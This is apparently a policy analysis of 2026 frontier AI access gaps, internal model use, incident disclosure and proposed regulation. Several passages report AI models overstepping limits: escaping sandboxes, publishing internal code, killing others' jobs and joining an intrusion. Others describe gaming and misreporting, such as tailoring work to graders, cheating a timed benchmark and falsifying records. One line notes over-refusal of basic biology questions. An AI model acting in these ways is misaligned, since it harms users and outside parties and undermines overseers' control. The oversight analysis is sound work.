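The harm went unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, found all three cases by the next day and notified the organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything, so Anthropic could have kept quiet with little risk. That makes this a better example of voluntary disclosure than OpenAI's, although Anthropic looked only because another company had published its own failure.

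More outsiders wouldn't necessarily have helped, because an outsider was already running the environment and also missed the open connection. Catching the problem required someone to read the test records. In a follow-up on August 31, Anthropic said it had generally run automated reviews only after tests, and on only a sample of transcripts. It has since built a filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and it now asks outside testers to confirm that an environment is sealed before they begin.

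Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment one. A month later it also listed two alignment problems: the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. It planned an independent review by METR, which could test that explanation.

Outside testers can cause the same kind of incident, as AISI did in July when Mythos 5 went beyond its hacking exercise. AISI found 19 unauthorized actions in 122 tests on seven models. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). AISI published its findings within about a week. But the tests began on July 25, four days after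 OpenAI publicly disclosed what its models had done in a similar exercise.

### Staff use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's reports on Mythos Preview cover everyday internal use in more detail, because the company's staff used the model for real work before the announcement. Early versions sometimes did far more than people had asked, and IST lists several cases from the model's system card. One version escaped a restricted environment and then publicized its success on public websites. Another posted internal code on a public page against the user's wishes. A third shut down everyone's test jobs when a user asked it to end just one.

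Anthropic lost some work and some of its material was exposed because of these failures, but it reported no damage to outsiders comparable to the Hugging Face break-in. Its staff could see most of the consequences, so an outside observer might not have stopped any of the failures sooner.

An outsider could have told the public sooner about problems in training. In February, Anthropic threw out three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had learned to tailor its work to its graders. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had no reviewer, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized models for their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. By April the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze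 changes for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks.

Anthropic's staff found and largely fixed these problems without outside pressure. They told some outsiders more than they told the public. For its April risk report, Anthropic planned to show the redacted passages to some external reviewers and ask whether the cuts were appropriate. It published its account of the discarded training on August 31, almost five months after the first Glasswing partners received the model.

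## How long the access gaps last and what the head start is used for

In 2026 the public waited between 13 days and about two months for the restricted models it eventually got, or for a successor of the same class. Some restrictions had no end date. The table lists the main gaps and their lengths in days.

| Model | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | February 24: Anthropic's staff start using an early version | April 7: Anthropic announces it, with access for partners | 42 |
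| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | April 7 | June 9: Fable 5 goes on general sale | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26: preview for about 20 partners | July 9: general release | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7: OpenAI's first public warning | September 3: launch | 27 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28: access for chosen cyber defenders | November 10: access for paying customers | 13 |
| Model 2 | July 15 at the latest: in use at Anthropic | No release planned as of August | No end date |

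April 7 to June 9 is 63 days. Adding the 42 days of internal use that Anthropic reported puts the company's staff 105 days ahead of the public. However, Fable 5 isn't the same model as Mythos Preview. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the first wide release from the more powerful Mythos tier.

The public then lost access to Fable 5 after three days. The model returned on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That was 85 days after the April announcement. Some users complained that the restored model refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks than before.

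The figure for Astra is less precise than it looks. On September 3, OpenAI gave the model only to selected organizations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Business customers got access the next day, as did Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Amazon's cloud customers got it on September 8 (AWS, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*). So most customers waited 28 to 32 days after the warning, depending on how they bought the model.

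Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu announced Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) and its wider release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Consumers still needed an AI Ultra subscription for that release, which starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026).

Only the entry for Mythos Preview includes the date internal use began. The others leave out the period when only the developer's staff had the model. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, this period typically lasts weeks or months. OpenAI based its August 7 warning on tests from the preceding days, so its staff had a version of Astra by then.

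### Why counting days can mislead

How much a delay matters depends on how far models advance in the meantime. As a rough guide:

*lead in ability = length of the delay × speed of progress*

Anthropic's data from April combine the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model. These scores recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods. At that pace, models improve as much in 63 days as they used to in about four to nine months, and a wait of 13 days corresponds to roughly three and a half to eight weeks of earlier progress. These figures are loose because the trend rests on a handful of models and Mythos Preview's score has a wide margin of error. Anthropic also didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

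A company can also finish its next model while the public is waiting for the last one, so the public may never catch up even if every wait ends on schedule. Anthropic had Model 2 by July 15, at most two weeks after Fable 5 came back.

Differences in permissions may never end. Anthropic reported that Fable 5, the public model, performed about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its filters passed flagged cybersecurity questions to that model. Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as developing exploits. Fable 5.1 later narrowed the difference by letting ordinary customers search source code for vulnerabilities, according to its system card. But in November, Fable 5.2 was still sending flagged cyber questions to Opus 4.8, while the restricted models had advanced. For the questions that remain blocked, the gap has probably grown since June.

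Customers who got Astra on September 4 did not get its most advanced cyber features either, as Axios had reported in advance in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Evidence from unreleased models

OpenAI's mathematical results are good evidence that companies have abilities the public lacks. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Axios mentions an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers. Because these problems were still open, nobody outside the company had published a solution, with or without the help of a public model, and Astra can't have found a finished answer in its training data. Mathematicians can also check a published proof without access to the model.

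The results are much weaker evidence of the size of the lead. A solved problem doesn't show how many others the model failed to solve, how much computing the company used, or how much its mathematicians contributed. A public model might have solved the same problems with as much computing and equally good help. To measure the difference, somebody would have to give both models the same open problems and resources.

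The lead may also have been short, because Astra, the model that had done the work, went on sale within days of OpenAI's statement.

Ordinary benchmarks can't supply the missing evidence. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, so a stronger internal model could score at most two percentage points higher. Anthropic's comparison of Model 2 with Mythos 5 had a different weakness, because its two measures gave leads of very different sizes.

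Some unreleased models will never be available for comparison. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The public can read about what that model did but can't find out how it compared with the models then on sale.

### AI research inside the companies

The developers use their models heavily to write software, including the software behind the next model. Google said AI generated 75% of its new code in April, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still had to approve the code. At Anthropic, Claude wrote 80% of the company's code by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported 90%, citing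 the company's filing for a share offering. The share may not have risen between the two reports, because The Decoder, reporting on the same paper as The Next Web, had already put it above 90%.

Programmers elsewhere seem to rely on AI less. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey covers an earlier period and counts assistance as well as generation.

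AI can write a large share of a company's code without speeding up the work by an equally large amount. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, reviewing it became the bottleneck. The company compared this to Amdahl's law, the computing rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If AI makes half of a project four times as fast, but the other half, such as code review and waiting for computers, takes as long as before, the project takes 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of the original time. It therefore runs 1.6 times as fast.

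In an Anthropic survey, technical staff reported that Mythos Preview multiplied their productivity by about four on average, though their answers varied widely. The company estimated that this would speed up its overall progress by a factor of less than two, because research also needs computing power and additional effort brings diminishing returns. That estimate depends on the company's assumptions about how progress responds to researchers' output.

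Even doubling the rate of progress would have a limited effect over six weeks. If Anthropic progressed at just under twice its normal rate during the 42 days of internal use, it would gain just under 42 extra days of progress. The staff were comparing their work with having no AI, but outsiders already had Opus 4.6 and other capable models, so the benefit of getting Mythos Preview early was smaller than that comparison implies. If the public models would have tripled the staff's productivity, Mythos Preview added only a third more.

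A more direct comparison comes from a test in which models try to speed up the training of a language model. Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup, compared with 34-fold for Opus 4.6. That is a considerable lead on a narrow task with a clear score. Mythos Preview also found a new way to cheat, by moving work outside the timed section, and Anthropic excluded the runs where it detected cheating.

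On less well-defined work, the model still needed close supervision. Anthropic asked 18 staff whether it could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and one thought it already could. Four others thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. The staff said it was weak at managing a vague task for a week and checking its own claims, among other things. When one user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster, it finished by running about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

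The faster progress that Anthropic measured in April also doesn't prove that AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and concluded that they had made the advances without much help from AI. It acknowledged that this was the hardest part of its case to support publicly because the research details are sensitive. The measurement also reflects the help that earlier models gave in building Mythos Preview, not what Mythos Preview contributed to its successors.

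Companies have given models more responsibility since then. OpenAI said Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision by other models. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading research is a larger role than writing code to somebody else's plan, but the percentage depends on how Anthropic defines "leads". Anthropic's redactions limit how far readers can check METR's October study of the resulting acceleration.

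The larger claims about AI building AI are forecasts. Anthropic's June paper described three possibilities. The first is that progress levels off, which Anthropic considered unlikely. The second, the path Anthropic believes it is on, is that people keep setting the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. The third is that AI systems improve themselves without people setting the pace. In that case, a few weeks of exclusive use could produce a lead that outsiders never close, which is why some people want a waiting period before a model helps to build its successor. The evidence from inside the companies so far shows a useful speedup, though people still slow the work at several points.

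### What partners and governments gain

Developers can also use a head start to do research in other industries. Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times as fast, according to the trade publication R&D World. Anthropic also said that the model, with only high-level guidance from people, had trained another model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. It planned to publish those results later. At the time, most outside biologists were using Fable 5, whose filters blocked much of their subject. The news site ForkLog reported in June that Anthropic intended to widen access for some biomedical work by the end of the year. By November 9, biomedical organizations could apply for Mythos 5.2.

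Business customers with early access mainly get time to prepare. Anthropic let some of them test Fable 5 before the launch and published their feedback with its announcement. A software company in that group could adapt its product in advance and sell the new version on launch day, while its competitors were only starting their tests. The advantage is plausible, but there is no known comparison of early partners' sales with those of companies that had to wait.

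Competition between developers can limit the advantage of early access. During the 13-day preview of Sol, about 20 partners had a model that Altman said was 54% more token-efficient on coding tasks. Quartz reported that this made Sol equal to or better than rival models. A company outside the preview could use one of those rivals, including Fable 5 once it returned on July 1. But from June 26 to June 30, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's newest model was on general sale, so early access gave partners a larger advantage.

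Early partners sometimes pay extra. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing members two and a half times as much per token as Mythos 5, which replaced it in June. Google instead offered Carbon to developers at half price for the first three weeks of general sale. A small security firm might find the later, cheaper model more useful than the early one.

Much less is known about what governments do with early access. Select government organizations were among those that regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, but how they used it isn't public.

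Officially, the US military had less access to Mythos Preview than many private companies did when the model came out. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Trump's June memorandum shows that the administration wants its security agencies to have the strongest models quickly, but the public record contains no measured military or intelligence gain from having one first.

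The government may also acquire a financial interest in these decisions. In July, Altman confirmed that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing a possible government stake in the company. As a shareholder, the government would profit from OpenAI's sales while influencing when OpenAI could start selling a model.

### How far behind open models are

A restriction protects much less once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. In the spring, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimated that Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, were three to seven months behind American models. Releases over the summer suggested a shorter lag in some areas. Less than two months after Fable 5 launched, Kimi K3 had caught up with it on at least one benchmark. In August, two to three months after the launch, GLM-5.3 came close to Fable 5 in programming.

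The lag looks longer when measured from internal use. Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model on February 24, five to six months before GLM-5.3 came out. Open models can therefore be close behind the models the public can buy but well behind the ones companies have internally.

Together these figures suggest a lag of about two to seven months. It may have changed since the summer, because Astra, Carbon and Fable 5.2 all came out after the open models in these comparisons. The lag in hacking ability is less certain than the lag in programming. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at turning known flaws into working exploits, so a model that writes software almost as well as Fable 5 may still be a much weaker attacker than Mythos 5.

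The 13-day waits for Sol and Carbon were too short for open models to undermine them, but the restriction on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities has now lasted almost eight months. If the estimated lag of three to seven months also holds for hacking, a Chinese model should have reached that level by early November. Anthropic forecast that other developers would catch up in early December at the earliest. Once an open model catches up, filters on hosted models would still stop a casual attacker with an ordinary account, but an attacker with the hardware and skill to run a large open model could avoid them. Defenders without those resources would still have to apply for access.

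## Rules that would make early access answerable

California, New York and the European Union require companies to manage the risks of using frontier AI models internally and to report on those risks to officials. None of the main laws on frontier AI limits how long a company can keep a model to itself.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
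| What officials receive | Summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | A general description of safety procedures; a detailed report on each model that goes on the market |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office of the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | When a model goes on the market, and after material changes |
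| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What the public sees | The company's safety framework, and a report when it releases a model | The same | The reports go to officials |

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish frameworks explaining how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and software overseeing it. They must also review those assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively internally". According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *Senate Third Reading* (2025), members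 of the public can report incidents, and the state's attorney general enforces the law. Developers must also give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and update them monthly on the company's response.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, copies most of this. It adds a requirement that large developers register and renew their registration every two years, so the state will at least have a list of the companies it oversees. Kwon and Casper note that the act lacks California's protections for whistleblowers and covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

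The EU's AI Act makes providers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risk", but isn't explicit about whether this duty covers models used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper think it usually does. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and its main exemption is for systems built solely for scientific research, so a model that helps a company develop its next commercial product shouldn't be exempt.

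Delaney and colleagues point out that the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, counts a developer's own use of a model as use. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or test other models, but they do so in the detailed model report, which is due only when the model goes on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the office mainly gets a general account of safety procedures, and a report if something goes seriously wrong.

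The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives a sympathetic account of SB 53 after its first year. It describes a system in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the state can then check their claims. It presents the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules, and notes that New York and Illinois have followed it. So far, however, the state mostly has to trust the companies, because it receives summaries and SB 53 provides no independent way to check them against the model or the original test results.

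### Three gaps in these laws

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in January 2026, before most of the year's restricted releases.

One problem is that it's unclear which models a rule covers. Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, so if 200 researchers rely on a model every day, their employer could still call this an experiment. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It would forbid companies to deploy models that don't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't cover a model that only the company's staff used.

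Another gap is that the rules assume a model changes little between reports. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable than it was in January. The company may still not have to disclose anything before its next quarterly summary, because it decides which changes are large enough to matter and each of these was small.

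Regulators still can't ask about a model they have never heard of. The same bill would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask and what to ask for. New York's register will list companies but not their internal models. California's officials may have learned of Anthropic's Model 2 before the public did in August, but only if one of the company's summaries mentioned it.

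Kwon and Casper suggest that the law could apply to any model that does work the company depends on, has access to sensitive systems or runs with weaker safeguards, whatever the company calls it. Regulators would struggle to verify those facts from outside. A limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to check, but it might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The penalties Kwon and Casper suggest include fines that rise with revenue, a ban on new releases until internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what an internal model can do. Penalties only work if somebody detects the violation, so they consider protection for whistleblowers essential.

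### What a better report would contain

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, designed a risk report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. A company would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe.

The report applies the same test of means, motive and opportunity to the model as to a malicious employee. Evidence of means includes the model's scores on research and engineering tasks and its ability to reason covertly. For motive, the company would report any cheating it had seen and the results of "honeypots", staged situations in which a model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and how well the company monitors it. Much of this could be public, apart from the confidential annex on insiders.

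Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, wrote a more detailed list for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It has 15 questions in four groups:

- **Capabilities:** how an internal model differs from the public ones, how it scores on a few tests relevant to AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to running unreleased models.
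- **Usage:** which tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards the company uses, how it has tried to break them, and how the model does on tests of misalignment.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, how many employees have access, and what the company plans to do if the model behaves worryingly.

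The framework covers any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can use the same model. Otherwise, a company could give its staff a version of a public model with fewer filters and wider permissions without having to report it. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. They would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or evaluators.

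Charnock and colleagues would start with four of the questions: which behaviors the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, which safeguards are in place, and how much of the training process people review. The last question could be the most revealing. Companies already publish the share of their code that AI writes, but those figures don't show how much of that code a person checked. Answers from several companies over a few years would show whether people were losing track of how new models are made.

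However, a report can only be as accurate as the company's own knowledge. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later hold the written record against them. That threat discourages lying more than it prevents mistakes. Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months that its contractors were working without the biology filter, so an honest report in that period would probably have listed the filter as a safeguard.

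### Public criteria for trusted partners

Better reports on internal use wouldn't help a hospital or a software company learn how to become a trusted partner under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses that problem and the order's reliance on the NSA director both to set the threshold for covered models and to apply it.

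It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research centers, nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government. These centers include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a national security center run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

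After consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A regional power company, for example, could see whether it qualified, and would have grounds to complain if a similar company got access and it didn't.

The proposal would do more to make assessors independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department funds these centers and includes the NSA, so an assessor would sometimes have to contradict its own sponsor. Its staff could still catch technical errors. NIST could publish the partner criteria before the proposal is adopted, since doing so would reveal nothing about the classified test.

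### A wait before a model helps to build the next one

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would give outsiders information about a company and the power to stop it. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. The law would also set capability levels that no company could pass without matching progress on safety and security.

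Anthropic had asked for less in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular public risk reports, at least one qualified independent evaluator per developer, and federal law that would replace state law on the safety matters it covered. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum, which would let California keep SB 53 or strengthen it.

The most unusual part of the plan is a waiting period after a company finishes a significantly more capable model, during which it couldn't use that model to improve the next one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The aim is to stop AI development from accelerating out of control once models can build their successors without human help, which Amodei thinks could happen soon.

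Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24. If such a rule had applied from that date, a 60-day wait would have ended on April 25 and a 90-day wait on May 25, about two weeks before the public got Fable 5. During the wait, staff could have used the model for safety and other work, but not to make its successors more capable.

Somebody would have to decide which models are "significantly more capable", and the answer can depend on the test. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, for example, looked much larger on one of Anthropic's measures than on another. Somebody would also have to check that staff weren't labeling forbidden research as something else, since safety work and capabilities work can look alike. The embedded evaluators would be best placed to check this.

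Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and says it may lengthen it. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes it might take six generations of models to get from self-improving AI to an extremely dangerous one. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days in total, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

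The AI Futures Project considers even that far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, while Lifland wants American research paused as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations.

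The wait alone also doesn't close the access gap. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If it finishes a model during that pause, its researchers could start building on it after 14 days, while the public would have no release date. Under Patel's rule, by contrast, the 90 days start only when the public has the model.

### The Manchester Compact

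Britain wants an international agreement on AI but has so far described it only in outline. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Burnham wants these principles settled before Britain passes its own AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September.

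Britain has a practical interest in the part about independent checks. Its AI Security Institute can test American models only while their developers agree and the US government doesn't object, and the government did object for a time in September. A compact could give the institute firmer access, but only if the United States signed it and it specified who may examine which models.

### Five questions for any rule

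Asking the same five questions of each law and proposal makes them easier to compare. Can the public read the criteria for a decision? Does the decision-maker give reasons? Does an outsider examine the model? Is there a time limit? Can anyone challenge the result?

| | Public criteria | Reasons | Outsider examines the model | Time limit | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's own framework | To the state, in confidence | No | On reports, not on internal use | Staff and the public can report problems; the attorney general can act |
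| RAISE Act | The company's own framework | To the state, in confidence | No | On reports, not on internal use | Weaker protection for staff than in California |
| EU rules | The Code, with risk limits the company sets | To the AI Office, mostly at release | Not as a rule for internal models | On reports, not on internal use | Officials can request more documents |
| Delaney and colleagues' risk report | A common template | A safety argument, partly public | No | A new report for each riskier model | Readers can dispute the argument |
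| Charnock and colleagues' framework | 15 standard questions | Public summary, details in confidence | No | A report at least every 90 days | Readers can compare answers over time |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Yes for partners; the test stays classified | An expert assessment for the agencies | Yes, government-funded centers | The order's 30 days | Agencies keep the final decision |
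| Amodei's plan | Capability levels set by law | Risk assessments before release | Yes, testers and embedded evaluators | A minimum wait of 60 to 90 days | Officials or testers can block the company |
| Manchester Compact | No text yet | Would cover disclosure | Would cover independent checks | None announced | None announced |

Most of the time limits concern paperwork. Amodei's wait restricts what a company does with its model, but it sets only a minimum time. Under any of these rules, a company could keep a model from the public forever. A legal maximum would be hard to defend, because some models are experiments and others may be too dangerous to sell. But a rule could reasonably require the company to justify withholding the model again at fixed intervals, and the 90-day reports that Charnock and colleagues propose could serve that purpose.

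Challenges to access decisions get the least attention. The existing laws let people report a danger, but they do little for a clinic that wants to know why a developer or an agency turned it down. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber program reapply, but its own staff review the new application. An appeal to someone outside the organization that made the decision would cost little and wouldn't require showing the applicant any classified material.

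### One prototype under each rule

The research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in is a hard case for all of these rules, because only a few OpenAI employees used it and the company never meant to release it.

SB 53 was in force at the time. OpenAI's published framework had to cover internal use in general, but didn't have to name this model. Because the model had so few users, the company could argue that its use was never "extensive". If OpenAI had assessed the model's catastrophic risk, a quarterly summary might have mentioned the model, but the public wouldn't have seen that summary.

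The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Most of the critical incidents that SB 53 defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that falsified their own records might qualify, but OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly dispute this. If the break-in did count, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it, 15 days after making the connection on July 20, and it told the public on July 21.

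A shorter deadline could have mattered more for the earlier warnings. Suppose OpenAI had treated its July 5 discovery that agents had taken over a shared service as a reportable incident. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have fallen on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut the intruder out. But OpenAI's security leaders hadn't understood what the agents were doing, so they might well not have filed a report. Even if they had, an official would have needed to read it at once and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests.

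In Europe, OpenAI would not have had to file a detailed report on a model it wasn't selling. But signatories of the Code must report serious cybersecurity breaches, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that these include breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems fits that description quite well. It is less certain that the Act applies to a prototype that a company uses only outside the EU.

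The two disclosure frameworks might have missed the model too. Delaney and colleagues let a company concentrate on its most capable or riskiest internal model. Charnock and colleagues cover models that do privileged work, which doesn't clearly include one that is only being tested. Their questions about safeguards could still have exposed the underlying weakness, because a full answer would have shown that OpenAI didn't monitor its agents' reasoning during hacking tests.

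The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would probably have revealed nothing, because it improves a voluntary review that depends on a planned release. Amodei's waiting period would also have been irrelevant, since the model did its damage during a test, not while building a successor. But his plan would have required a risk assessment when training began, and its embedded evaluators could have seen the agents' messages in May and the alarm on June 27. The evaluators would have had a better chance than any official of noticing in time, though OpenAI's own staff saw the same signs and let the tests continue.

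### Leaks, delay, capture and overload

Each rule that gives outsiders more information about a model also creates another place where that information can leak. Charnock and colleagues worry that details of a company's monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid it. Rivals could learn from computing figures that a big training run had started, and speed up their own research in response. Companies could publish averages, or publish after a short delay, and send the rest to regulators over the secure channels that auditors already use. Kwon and Casper point out that bank, nuclear and drug regulators handle comparable secrets. But SB 53 lets California pass reports on to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, and those copies are harder to protect than the original.

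A duty to disclose every fault they find can also discourage companies from looking for faults. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could keep some findings confidential, which would encourage honesty but leave the public relying on the reviewers.

Delay worries companies because their leads are short. Parekh cites Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A 90-day wait is a quarter to a half of that lead over China, but the company would lose only the extra speed the new model provides, because its researchers would keep working with their previous one. If the new model would have doubled the pace of progress, the loss would be 90 days of progress at the old pace, and a smaller improvement would mean a smaller loss. A law would also apply equally to American rivals,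 unlike a voluntary wait such as Anthropic's.

Critics of Amodei's plan are more suspicious of its author. Axios (December 2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reported that David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company shapes the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in National Review that Amodei's proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic. The usual reply is that such rules apply only to the biggest developers. Startups dispute that the $500 million revenue threshold in state laws spares them extra work, according to an article in Lawfare, which recommends judging this by their experience instead of the text of a bill.

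Some of these rules carry a greater risk of capture than others. A large company can afford licensed testers and a team of evaluators more easily than a newcomer that has just reached the frontier, so those parts of Amodei's plan could protect the leading companies from competition. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would have the opposite effect, because the organizations that already know the criteria would lose the most from publication.

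Regulators may also receive more than they can read. METR found twelve developers with published safety policies in 2025. If all of them reported every three months, an agency would get 48 reports a year, plus another whenever a company's use of AI changed significantly. Delaney and colleagues would therefore make the length of a report depend on how much the risk had grown. A company whose models had barely changed could mostly confirm its last report, and officials could spend their time on the other reports.

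These rules would still need people who can tell a sound safety argument from a weak one, and those people have other job offers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.
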